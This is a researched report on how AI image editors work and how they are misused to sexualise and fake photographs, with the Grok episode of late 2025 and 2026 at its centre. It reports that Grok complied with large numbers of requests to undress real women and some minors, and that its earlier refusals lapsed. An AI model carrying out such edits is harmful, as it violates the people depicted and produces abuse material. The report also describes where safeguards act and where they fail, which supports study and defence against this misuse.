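# Misuse of AI image editors to fake or sexualise photographs, and the safeguards against it

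## How AI image editors work and where a safeguard can act

An AI image editor takes a picture and a written request, such as "remove the lamp post", and returns a changed picture. Such editors are called instruction-based because the user describes the change in ordinary words and does not need to draw, mask or paint anything. They are now a mass product. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) says the company's image tools make 4 billion pictures a week, up from the 3 billion reported two months earlier in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Both figures include pictures made from scratch as well as edited photographs, so the number of edits is unknown.

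Most edits are presumably mundane, such as tidying a holiday photograph or changing a product's colour, but the same software can make a clothed person appear nude, put a politician at a scene that never took place, or change the total on a receipt. Non-consensual intimate imagery means nude or sexual pictures of an identifiable person, real or faked, that are made or shared without that person's consent. If the person is a minor, the picture is child sexual abuse material, even if it was made from an ordinary school photograph. An undressing tool, also called a "nudifier" in laws and the press, is an app, site or feature that makes a clothed person in a photograph appear nude or nearly nude.

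People who agree that this misuse is harmful still disagree about where to stop it. Some want the editor to refuse harmful edits. Others would mark every edited picture so that viewers can tell it was edited, or treat photographs before posting so that later edits fail. Still others would ban undressing tools and hold their makers responsible, or leave general tools open and punish the people who abuse them. These proposals act at different stages between the original photograph and the published fake, and their merits depend a good deal on how those stages work.

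### From noise to an edited photograph

Instruction-based editing grew out of diffusion models, which produce pictures by removing noise. Developers train a neural network to predict the random noise they have added to pictures. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, while a written caption steers each prediction. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model of this type, works on a compressed version of the picture (the "latent"), which saves computation.

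An image generator that works from captions is poorly suited to editing. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) point out in *InstructPix2Pix* that the captions "a picture of a cat" and "a picture of a black cat" may produce two quite different cats, whereas an editor has to return the same cat in black. According to the survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024), their system was the first to learn editing from instructions ("Remove the hat") instead of from descriptions of the finished picture.

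The three researchers needed photographs from before and after an edit, with the matching instruction. Such data is hard to collect in bulk, so they generated it. They took 700 captions of real pictures and, for each one, wrote by hand an edit instruction and a caption for the edited picture. They used these to fine-tune GPT-3, a language model, which then did the same for hundreds of thousands of other captions. For "photograph of a girl riding a horse", it produced the instruction "have her ride a dragon" and a new caption to match.

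Stable Diffusion turned each pair of captions into a pair of pictures. To keep the two pictures alike, the researchers used a technique called Prompt-to-Prompt, in which the second picture reuses some of the internal weights that tie words to places in the first. The right amount of reuse depends on the edit, since turning a horse into a dragon changes a picture more than turning a blue coat red. The researchers had no rule for choosing the amount, so they generated 100 pairs of pictures for every pair of captions, each with a random amount of reuse. They then used CLIP, a model that places pictures and text on a common scale, to filter out pairs in which the change between the pictures did not match the change between the captions. The corpus of instructions and captions came to 454,445 examples. All the training pictures were synthetic, but the finished editor could edit real photographs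 in seconds.

During an edit the network receives the noisy latent, the source picture and the text instruction. In training, the researchers had blanked out the picture in 5% of examples, the instruction in another 5%, and both in a further 5%, so the network can also make a prediction with either one missing. Each step combines three predictions: $e_0$, made with both blanked out; $e_I$, made with the photograph alone; and $e_{IT}$, made with the photograph and the instruction together. The software adds them up like this:

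$$\tilde{e}=e_0+s_I\,(e_I-e_0)+s_T\,(e_{IT}-e_I)$$

Each $e$ on the right is an estimate of how to move the noisy picture towards a plausible one, and the software acts on the adjusted estimate, $\tilde{e}$. The bracket after the weight $s_I$ is the difference the photograph makes, and the bracket after the weight $s_T$ is the further difference the instruction makes once the photograph is included. When both weights are 1, the other terms cancel and only $e_{IT}$ remains. Raising $s_I$ pulls the result towards the source photograph, and raising $s_T$ strengthens the edit. Brooks and colleagues got their best results with $s_I$ between 1 and 1.5 and $s_T$ between 5 and 10, but still tuned the weights separately for each picture.

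Keeping the photograph competes with carrying out the edit. The researchers measured this trade-off by fixing the text weight at 7.5 and raising the image weight from 1.0 to 2.2. At equal edit strength, their editor kept notably more of the source than SDEdit, an earlier method that partly covers a photograph in noise and rebuilds it from a new caption. Their editor still failed fairly often, so a forger in 2022 would have had to discard many attempts. It sometimes altered far more than the instruction asked for or changed the wrong object, and it could not shift the viewpoint.

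### The editors of 2025 and 2026

InstructPix2Pix fed a compressed copy of the photograph into the network alongside the noise, and passed the instruction through a component designed for captions. It had no component that analysed the photograph in light of the instruction. The multimodal editors that followed add that step. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's model team, reported that its Qwen-Image-Edit sends the photograph to both a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together and controls the meaning of the edit, and an image encoder, which controls appearance. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes Google's editor as "built on Gemini", the company's general-purpose model. It is hard to tell from such brief descriptions how closely the closed editors resemble Qwen's design.

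Developers can now also grade and train editors directly on leaving the rest of the photograph alone, which InstructPix2Pix did unreliably. For *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators scored edits from 1 to 4 on visual quality and on instruction following, with unrequested changes counted as a fault in the second score. The researchers used the roughly 200,000 resulting comparisons to train a model that grades edits automatically, then used that model to pick the best 20,000 examples from a noisy public dataset. An open editor trained on that selection scored 7.1 out of 10 on one benchmark, a modest gain over the 6.7 scored by the same editor trained on the full set.

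OpenAI released its current editor, Images 2.6, on November 4, 2026. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Google began moving its Google Pics app to Nano Banana 2.1 on November 16, and that the update makes unrequested edits less likely. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok (now called SpaceXAI in The Next Web's *Grok’s image tools get a professional upgrade*), released Imagine Image 2.0 in August. xAI's *Image 2.0* (2026) describes a "magic wand" that edits only the region the user points at. Alibaba's newest model, Qwen-Image-2.1, dates from September and combines generation and editing, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026). The German company Black Forest Labs makes Flux-Kontext, one of the editors whose output Wu and colleagues collected for grading in 2025.

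For safeguards, the more important division is between hosted and open-weight tools. A hosted editor, such as ChatGPT's, runs on its provider's servers, so the provider receives every photograph and request. People can download an open-weight model and run it privately, outside the maker's control. Qwen-Image-2.1 is a small open-weight model, with 7 billion parameters compared with 20 billion in the 2025 Qwen-Image. It runs on consumer graphics cards and accepts up to ten reference pictures at once, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1* (2026). Commercial users need a separate licence from Alibaba, but this is only a legal condition and does not involve checking any pictures.

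### Why editing is different from generating

A text-to-image generator given the words "a woman in a red coat" invents a woman, whereas an AI image editor starts with a photograph of a real woman on a real street. Most of the edited picture is still accurate, including her face, the shopfront behind her and the light. The false part may be small, and the accurate parts make it more believable, because someone who doubts the picture and checks the shopfront will find that it exists.

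Improvements in AI image editing can also make misuse easier, because ordinary users and forgers both want edits that preserve a person's likeness. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) reported from early testing that Images 2.5 was much better at preserving the likeness of people and pets. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the company's safety document for the model, was published on the day the model launched. It acknowledged that the model's greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, including sexual and political ones.

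Faked photographs are much older than AI, but manual retouching took software, practice and often hours of work on each picture, which limited the number of capable forgers. The undressing apps that appeared from 2019 removed the need for skill. Each did only one thing, which fits Brooks and colleagues' observation that editing models traditionally handled a single task, such as translating one type of image into another. An app that only undresses people can be banned outright with little effect on anyone else. A general editor could use the same model to undress a stranger or recolour a coat, so any rule has to separate the two uses.

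### One request, from upload to posting

Suppose a shopkeeper has a photograph of his sister in a blue coat and asks a hosted editor to "change the coat to red". The request is harmless, and it goes through every point where a safeguard could act.

The provider chooses the training data long before a user opens the app. OpenAI filters its data to reduce personal information and uses classifiers to prevent or reduce harmful material, including sexual content involving minors. A model that has seen little of such material should be worse at producing it, although an editor needs some knowledge of bodies to dress them. Training data for editors has included edits of real people from the start. One machine-written example used for InstructPix2Pix changes the caption of a photograph of a named actress at an awards ceremony so that she becomes a zombie.

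The next stage is the request. The provider's usage policy sets out what users may make, and filters help enforce it. A filter is a classifier that blocks a request, an uploaded picture or a finished picture. In ChatGPT, a language model checks the wording against policy before the image model receives anything. A request for a red coat should pass. Blocking a harmless request like this is called over-refusal, and with billions of pictures a week, even a low rate of it would annoy a great many people.

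The uploaded picture needs to be checked too, because a request that is harmless for a photograph of a shop mannequin may not be harmless for one of a child. OpenAI therefore runs a monitoring model over the image and the text together. The sister could also have acted here, without the provider's help, by adding a protective perturbation to the photograph before it went online. This is a small change meant to spoil later AI edits. If it worked, it would presumably spoil the red coat edit too, because the perturbation is in the pixels regardless of what the user intends.

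The output check runs after the editor makes the picture and before the shopkeeper sees it. This check is useful because editors don't do only what users ask. When Brooks and colleagues told their editor to make people look like flight attendants or doctors, the results reflected stereotypes about which gender does which job. Providers can also review an account's history. OpenAI suspends some accounts after repeated misuse, a practice its system card describes for biological risks in particular.

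The editor then marks the finished file. Content Credentials are a signed record of how the picture was made and edited, attached to the file under a standard called C2PA. A watermark is a hidden signal in the pixels that a matching detector can read. OpenAI applies both, using Google DeepMind's SynthID for the watermark. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) introduced a public tool for checking them. Neither mark blocks anything, and the red coat edit gets the same marks as a forged news photograph. For pictures without a mark, forensic software looks for traces of editing.

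When the shopkeeper posts the picture, the platform can label it, remove it, limit its spread or close his account. A platform usually has less information than the editor had, because it receives the edited picture without the original photograph or the request. X is a partial exception because Grok's editor and the social network are closely tied. TechSpot reported that after users made sexualised pictures of women and children with Grok, X introduced limits and the European Commission opened an investigation.

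Law can apply to everyone on this path. EU law gives different duties to the provider, which puts an AI system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Law often works through the other safeguards. For example, OpenAI extended its provenance marking to text in the EU in October 2026 to comply with the AI Act. Criminal law applies at the end, to the person who made or shared a harmful picture, and it depends on somebody identifying that person.

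If the shopkeeper runs Qwen-Image-2.1 on his own computer, no company reads his request or looks at the photograph, and he has no account to lose. Filters and marks work only if his software includes them and he leaves them switched on. The maker's choice of training data still gives some protection, but less than in a hosted tool, because other people can train a downloaded model further, much as Brooks and colleagues did to turn Stable Diffusion into an editor. The other safeguards are any protection his sister put on her photograph and, once the edited image is posted, the platform and the law.

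## Sexualised edits of real people: what has been measured

Outsiders cannot count most AI edits that undress people in photographs, because someone who runs an open-weight model at home or pays an undressing site can keep the result private. The main exception is xAI's Grok, whose account on X replies in public. In the last days of 2025, X users began asking it in large numbers to undress people, and journalists and researchers could collect the pictures as they appeared.

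Two estimates of how often Grok produced sexualised images differ widely. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* cites the detection company Copyleaks, which found roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it watched on December 31. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives an average of 190 sexualised images a minute over 11 days, based on an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. Both may be right, since they cover different days and count different things.

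### The Grok episode, May 2025 to January 2026

The @Grok account began generating pictures in March 2025 and editing them about a month later, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's investigation findings, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). On May 6, Maiberg (2025), in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*, reported that users were replying to women's photographs and asking Grok to undress the women. Grok posted the edited picture, with the woman in a bikini or lingerie, in the same thread. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, had spotted the practice. Newcombe, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*, noted that Grok refused to make people fully nude and that the users numbered in the dozens, many apparently in Kenya at first. Grok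 started to decline such requests after the press coverage, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*.

Those refusals evidently did not hold. In July 2025 xAI gave Grok a new image model, Grok Imagine, which better preserved the face in the original photograph. In August it added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own website, according to the timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). In Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog The Midas Project, said his group had warned in August that xAI's image generator was essentially an undressing tool.

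On December 23 and 24, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures across X, including pictures posted by other people. Some press reports date the feature to December 29. The button took users to Grok's website, where the result stayed private unless they posted it. Users who tagged the @Grok account instead received the edit as a public reply, usually under the victim's post. X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that they began investigating on December 28. On the same day, the @Grok account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls, with their ages estimated at 12 to 16.

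The surge came three days later, on December 31, when Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported that the account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times as many. Musk probably accelerated an existing trend, since the companies were investigating it before he joined in.

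X then restricted the account twice. On January 8 (January 9 in some timelines) it limited @Grok's image features to paying subscribers. AI Forensics found that verified accounts made 22% of the pictures before that change and virtually all of them afterwards. On January 14 X announced that it had stopped the account from editing real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. According to Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, X also said it would block users from generating such pictures in countries where they are illegal. xAI told the Canadian regulator that the second restriction also covered Grok's own app and website, but Conger and colleagues reported that both still let users generate sexual content in private.

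### Six counts of the same flood

Researchers measured the surge in several ways. Reuters reporters reviewed ten minutes of public requests to Grok on January 2. For *Grok Unleashed* (2026), Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, gathered 20,000 of Grok's images without filtering for content and had Google's Gemini model describe each one. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed 24 hours of the account's output, and Bloomberg first published the count in *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). For *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR) searched an hour of requests by keyword. The New York Times and CCDH each classified part of the output and used the result to estimate the total. CCDH's working figures appear in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

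| Count | Period | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Ten minutes, January 2 | Requests to put people in bikinis | 102 requests, at least 21 fully met and 7 partly |
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 pictures | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | 24 hours, January 5 to 6 | Pictures posted by @Grok | About 6,700 sexualised pictures an hour |
| CIR | One hour, January 7 | 1,625 requests found by keyword | 72% concerned women, and 98% of those were sexualised |
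| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | 4.4 million pictures counted, 525,000 classified | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women |
| CCDH, in The Decoder | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 sampled from 4.6 million | 65%, or about 3 million, were sexualised |

Indicator reported Oh's figure as 6,700 pictures in 24 hours, but Bloomberg's original report gave "about 6,700 every hour". Only the hourly figure fits the other evidence. The New York Times estimated 1.8 million pictures in nine days, which is about 8,300 an hour. If Grok had produced only 6,700 a day, that estimate would be about 30 times too high.

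Oh also calculated that 85% of all Grok's pictures were sexualised, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg article. If that share comes from the same 24 hours, Oh saw about 7,900 pictures an hour in total, whereas the New York Times count averages over 20,000 an hour. Either Grok produced far fewer pictures than average on January 5 or Oh's collection missed many of them.

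The Reuters count is much lower, at roughly 600 requests an hour, but it covered only one type of request, and most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes. Reuters also compared the requests with the results. Grok fully met about a fifth of them, and fully or partly met somewhat more than a quarter. CIR counted only requests, some of which may have produced nothing. Its analysts also searched for abusive keywords, so the 98% is a poor guide to how people generally used Grok. The contrast with men is more informative, as 66% of the requests about men were sexualised, and many aimed at ridicule, including ethnic and racial caricature.

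Much of the difference between the three percentages for whole samples (41%, 53% and 65%) disappears when all three are limited to women. Conger and colleagues' 41% already counted only women. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, which puts the share of pictures showing such women at about 43%. The Independent reported that CCDH's estimate included almost two million sexualised pictures of women, which is just under 43% of 4.6 million. Some agreement is to be expected because the periods overlap, but three groups using different software reached nearly the same answer, so a faulty classifier is unlikely to explain the total.

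### From 101 pictures to 23,000

The most widely repeated number from the episode is CCDH's estimate that Grok made more than 23,000 sexualised pictures of children. It rests on 101 pictures in the sample. If $N$ is the total number of pictures, $n$ the size of the sample and $k$ the number of matches, the estimate is

$$N\times\frac{k}{n}=4{,}621{,}000\times\frac{101}{20{,}000}\approx 23{,}300$$

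Each picture in the sample therefore represents about 231 on X. The count of 101 matches would vary between random samples, with a standard error of $\sqrt{k(1-k/n)}$, or about 10. A 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 81 to 121 matches, which corresponds to between 18,800 and 27,900 pictures on X. The larger estimate of 3 million has a much smaller relative sampling error, about 31,000 either way, because it is based on 12,995 matches.

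These intervals assume that every picture in the sample was classified correctly, which matters a great deal for the pictures of children. CCDH used AI to help sort the sample, and its table calls the people in these pictures "likely children". Judging age from a face is hard even for people, and harder when software has redrawn the body. If the sorting wrongly put one in a thousand of the other pictures into this group, it would add 20 false matches, a fifth of the whole count. Missed children would make the count too low.

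Bouchaud's results give some idea of how much the judgement matters. Gemini classified 2% of the 20,000 pictures, about 400, as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, but most of these were not sexualised. Bouchaud went through them by hand and identified 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. Thirty is well below 101, and sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. However, Bouchaud's sample ended a week earlier, and CCDH used a broader definition that covered sexual positions and fluids meant to look sexual as well as underwear and swimwear. There is good evidence that Grok made thousands of such pictures, but the figure of 23,000 is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

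### Whose pictures, and with whose consent

A larger weakness of all the totals based on finished pictures is that they don't show what Grok changed. Under CCDH's definition, a picture of a woman in a swimsuit counts as sexualised even if she was wearing it in the original photograph and asked Grok only to change the colour of the sea behind her. Without the requests and the source photographs, nobody can say how many of the 3 million pictures were sexual before the edit, how many showed invented people, or how many were made with consent.

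Some of the requests certainly came from people editing their own pictures. Indicator observed in January that a sizable part of the visible feed seemed to come from adult performers who were asking Grok to undress their pictures to attract attention, and that some of these performers were AI-generated. Other evidence suggests that such cases were a minority. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok and found that 95% were replies. In 97.5% of the replies, the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. This evidence is indirect, because only about a quarter of the mentions asked for a picture and people also post photographs of someone else.

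A later study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), could examine the requests themselves. After X declined a request for research access made in late 2025, the researchers used ten accounts of their own to sample Grok's public replies at random times from February 19 to March 27, 2026, when X had already introduced its limits. They collected about 2 million conversations, of which 50,041 contained a picture made by Grok that they could still retrieve. An open vision-language model read each of the 50,041, compared the pictures before and after, and flagged 2,643 as cases in which a user had explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. One of the researchers reviewed all the flagged cases and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations.

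In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Leaving those out lowers the rate to 2.94%. The wording of a request is weak evidence of consent, since a user can lie about being the subject, and someone writing in the third person may have permission. But even if all 57 claims were true, they would account for under 4% of the confirmed cases.

CCDH counted any picture with a sexualised appearance, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok had carried out on real people, and they have no data from before X's restrictions. The drop from CCDH's 65% to their 3% therefore does not show the effect of those restrictions. Their reviewer also rejected 42% of the cases that the model had flagged, which is a reason for caution about automated counts in general. Spotting a bikini is easier than judging a request, so the January counts probably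 have a lower error rate, but Bouchaud's manual check covered only 100 pictures.

When three of the researchers separately labelled 200 conversations, they also disagreed with one another about whether some of the people were real and whether some of the pictures were intimate. Each reviewer decided what counted as "intimate". Many of the confirmed edits fell short of nudity. Of all confirmed edits, 60% made clothing more revealing and 42% removed clothing or increased nudity, with considerable overlap.

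The study's confirmed cases came from 839 users, 4.2% of those who had asked Grok for a picture. Nine of them accounted for a fifth of the cases. About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women, the same share that Bouchaud had found among people in minimal attire, and most conversations concerned a single person. The model classified 23% of the targets as private individuals, but this figure is unreliable because the model matched human labels of a person's public role only 52% of the time, often confusing private individuals with people who post for an audience.

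### Undressing tools, schools and blackmail

Before Grok, a person who wanted to humiliate someone in this way had to find a capable tool, obtain a photograph, make the fake in private and then publish it elsewhere. Fontana and colleagues argue that Grok combined these steps into one public reply. In Oh's data on public output, Grok produced 6,700 sexualised pictures an hour, while the other five leading websites for this material averaged 79. These figures may somewhat overstate the difference in total output, because researchers may be unable to count pictures that an undressing app sends directly to the customer.

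Dedicated tools were doing harm on a large scale well before 2025. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to research cited by Conger and colleagues. It has since closed. Fontana and colleagues review academic studies of the trade, including one of 20 undressing websites. Many of the sites were aimed at pictures of women, and some also offered to place the person in a sexual position.

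Abusers seem to be increasingly targeting people they know. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) collected 24,105 items of AI undressing material from one board on the anonymous forum 4chan over 41 days, nearly 600 a day. The main targets were people who are not celebrities. Users of the board post a photograph and ask others to undress the person in it, and 22.6% of these requests received a response, many from a small group of active providers. The board is devoted to such requests, so the figures do not show how common the practice is elsewhere.

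School cases fit that pattern. ClothOff, an undressing app, became widely known in 2023 after boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used it on ordinary photographs of local girls and shared the results on messaging apps. More than 20 girls, aged 11 to 17, came forward. Police also investigated an attempt to extort money from one of them with a faked nude. Such blackmail can work even if the fake is unconvincing, because the victim may fear that classmates or parents will see the picture, whether or not they believe it. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada lists sexual blackmail, grooming and lost employment among the risks of sexualised fakes, but does not estimate how often they occur.

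Official figures count removed posts and police investigations. They are much smaller than the estimates from samples and cannot be converted into a number of victims. X told the Canadian regulator that by March 6, 2026, after reports from users in Canada, it had removed 126 posts that it identified as child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate imagery. That number depends on whether victims find and report the picture and whether X agrees with them. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce such a figure for its standalone app and website. Irish police had 244 investigations connected with Grok by early March, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material. An investigation may cover one picture or hundreds, and police open one only when somebody has complained or an agency has passed on a case.

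Private use of Grok has been measured the least. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, reported that people had used the standalone Grok app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator. AI Forensics analysed two thousand conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity and was far more explicit than the @Grok account's public replies. Some of it appeared to show minors, and the group passed that material to French authorities. These findings show that such material exists, but not what share of private use it makes up. X's data would help fill the gaps, but X turned away Fontana and colleagues. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, writes that X also blocked research by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch into sexual fakes on the network, a problem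 that Marsh says goes well beyond Grok.

### What victims describe

On New Year's Eve, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself in a red dress with her cat. The next day she saw users asking Grok to strip her to a bikini and assumed it would refuse. Nearly naked pictures of her soon circulated on X. She told Reuters that she wanted to hide from everyone and was "feeling shame for a body that is not even mine". She felt this shame even though the requests were public and many viewers would therefore have known the pictures were fake.

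Complaining often made matters worse. When Yukari protested on X, other users asked Grok for more explicit versions. The Star reported that the pictures of an influencer who goes by BBJess also became more extreme after she criticised them. Maddie, a 23-year-old student, found that two strangers had altered a photograph of her and her boyfriend in a bar, first removing him and then undressing her in stages. She and her friends reported the pictures to X but received no reply, and the pictures were still online when the article appeared.

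Some victims would lose income if they left X. Mikomi, a costume performer who also posts erotica, needs the platform for her job. She said that users took her existing pictures as permission to sexualise her in ways she had never agreed to. One user mocked her as a cancer survivor in a request. She tried blocking Grok and publicly refusing consent, but neither worked. CIR's analysts also found people asking why women, including one in a wedding dress, had posted photographs of themselves at all. Victims of leaked nudes have long been blamed in this way, and now people who never took a nude picture are too.

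Journalists chose these accounts, and people who have been badly hurt may be more willing to speak, or much less. More systematic evidence comes from research on image-based sexual abuse in general, which includes sharing real intimate pictures without consent. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2021 study, based on interviews with 75 people, that found harm beyond immediate distress, including ruptured relationships, isolation and a feeling that one's whole existence was under threat. The interviews took place before instruction-based editors existed, so they don't show whether a picture everyone knows is fake does the same damage as a leaked photograph. The accounts from January 2026 suggest that much of the harm is the same. People in those accounts also described watching strangers request the pictures, one after another, under their own posts.

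## Faked events, documents and evidence

A sexualised fake can humiliate the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake, but most other deceptive edits work only if someone believes them, such as a rail controller, voter, loan officer or refund clerk. These other edits fall into five types by what they falsify: an event, a person's conduct or expression, someone's identity, a document, or damage to goods. Journalists have documented faked events, expressions and identities in some detail. Records of forged documents and faked damage mostly stay in company files, so the evidence on them comes from experiments, interviews and the firms that lose money.

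### A crocodile, a bridge and an arrest

On August 20, 2026, a landscaper working for a contractor at Pandan Reservoir in Singapore told a colleague he had seen a crocodile in the water. His photograph of it was his own picture of the reservoir with a crocodile added by an AI tool. His supervisor reported the supposed sighting, according to CNA's *PUB says AI detection tools gave 'inconclusive' results on Pandan Reservoir crocodile* (2026). PUB, the national water agency, and the National Parks Board suspended all water activities, and the parks board hired a specialist to track the animal. The suspension lasted two days, according to Lim's *Man, 30, to be charged over fake photo of crocodile sighting* (2026).

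AI detection tools gave PUB inconclusive results. A PUB employee exposed the hoax by finding screenshots of the AI chat on the landscaper's phone. *5 weeks’ jail for man who used AI to create fake image* (Chua, 2026) reports that he had used the tool a second time to convince his supervisor that the picture was real. The court heard that he had done it for his own amusement and had not expected so much trouble. On December 3 he was sentenced to five weeks in jail for transmitting an image he knew to be false. There would have been little reason for a filter to block his edit, since adding an animal to a landscape is an ordinary request.

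In a better-known case, a picture that seemed to show major damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster, north-west England, spread on social media after a magnitude 3.3 earthquake on December 3, 2025. Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of the picture at half past midnight and immediately stopped all trains over the bridge, according to the fact-checking site Misbar (2025). The stoppage lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight services, 1News (2025) reported. Engineers confirmed that the bridge was intact. *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a commentary by the law firm CMS, calls the image "digitally altered" but adds that its precise origin is unverified, so it may have been generated entirely from a text prompt rather than edited from a photograph.

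Neither picture had to be fully convincing. A rail controller who waits for proof that a bridge has collapsed risks a derailment, so even a small chance that the picture is real justifies stopping the trains. The rail minister, Lord Hendy, said in a written answer to Parliament that Network Rail had treated the image like any other unsolicited and unconfirmed report (Parallel Parliament, *Railways*, 2025). A hoax phone call might therefore have had the same effect, and better image editors are only part of the problem.

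A government can also publish a fake. On January 22, 2026, the White House posted a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer arrested over a protest at a Minnesota church, that had been altered to show her crying. The fake was easy to expose because the account of Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security Secretary, had already posted the original, according to Fortune (2026). The Minnesota Star Tribune's *White House posted altered photo depicting activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying* (2026) set the two pictures side by side and quoted her attorney, who said she had been "calm and composed". The Intercept (2026) reported that a Google watermarking system also flagged the image at first. The day after the White House post, Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026).

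The harm here is harder to measure than train delays. The edit made a woman facing criminal charges look broken, and the caption called her a "far-left agitator". A White House spokesperson responded to the criticism with "The memes will continue." The administration had shared many AI pictures before, but some were cartoonlike and unlikely to be mistaken for news photographs. If an official can pass off a realistic fake as a joke once it is exposed, exposure probably does little to discourage further fakes.

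Biryukov (2026), in *Campaign mailer in House race spawns accusations of AI manipulation*, reported that a mailer attacking Rebecca Bennett, a Democrat running for Congress, used a "likely doctored" image of her, though the alteration is unconfirmed.

### Why software cannot unmask a face

On January 7, 2026, a masked federal immigration agent shot and killed Renée Good, 37, in Minneapolis. Within hours, X users were asking Grok to "unmask" the agent, and pictures of a man without a mask began to circulate, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026). *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting* (Duke, 2026) traced them to screenshots of a video in which the agent wore a mask. No camera had recorded him without it before or after the shooting.

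Users then attached the name of a gun shop owner in Springfield, Missouri, to the invented face. He told PolitiFact that he had never been to Minnesota. One Facebook post showed an unmasked man in the agent's gear, with a request to help identify him and to call the Minneapolis police immediately.

People who make such requests seem to assume that the face is still somewhere in the file and that good enough software can bring it out. But blurring destroys information. Take a face stored as 64 × 64 pixels, which is 4,096 brightness values, and replace each block of 8 × 8 pixels with its average. Only 64 values remain. Write the original face as a list of numbers, $x$, the averaging as a matrix, $A$, and the blurred picture as $y$. Then

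$$y=Ax \quad\text{and}\quad A(x+z)=y \ \text{ for every } z \text{ with } Az=0$$

Here $z$ is any set of changes that averages to zero within each block, such as making one pixel lighter and its neighbour darker by the same amount. There are 4,096 − 64 = 4,032 independent ways to make such changes, so an enormous number of different faces produce exactly the same blurred picture. Software that returns one sharp face has to choose among them. Bayes' rule shows what the choice depends on:

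$$p(x\mid y)\propto p(y\mid x)\,p(x)$$

$p(y\mid x)$ measures how well a candidate face fits the blurred picture. All the faces just described fit it equally well, so the choice between them depends on $p(x)$, the model's estimate of how likely each face is in general. The model learned this from photographs of other people, so the new detail can be sharp and lifelike without being evidence of what this person looks like. An expert quoted by NPR said that AI enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details".

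A mask hides more than a blur, because the image holds no data about the covered part of the face, not even the averaged pixels a blur would leave. The agent's visible features narrow the possibilities slightly, but they also make the result more persuasive because they are real. An editor that starts from random noise can produce a different jaw on each attempt, and several versions of the unmasked agent circulated. Software can sometimes recover real detail from a video by combining many slightly different views of an uncovered face, since each frame adds information. That could not work here because the agent wore the mask throughout.

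Gizmodo reported that Google's Gemini labelled one of the fakes "likely a real photograph". Gemini can check for the watermark that Google's own tools add, but this picture was made with another company's tool.

### Forged documents and damaged goods

Forged bank statements rarely make the news, because lenders either miss them or just turn down the loan. No public case of one is as well documented as the crocodile case. The most detailed recent evidence comes from an experiment by Scam.ai, which sells fraud detection and so has an interest in showing that people miss forgeries.

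In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) took 47 genuine financial documents belonging to one consenting person. AI agents replaced that person's identity with the identities of three invented loan applicants but left every amount, date and balance unchanged, producing 134 forged files. The team hired three people with experience in loan processing or underwriting and gave each of them one applicant's package, without telling them that anything had been altered.

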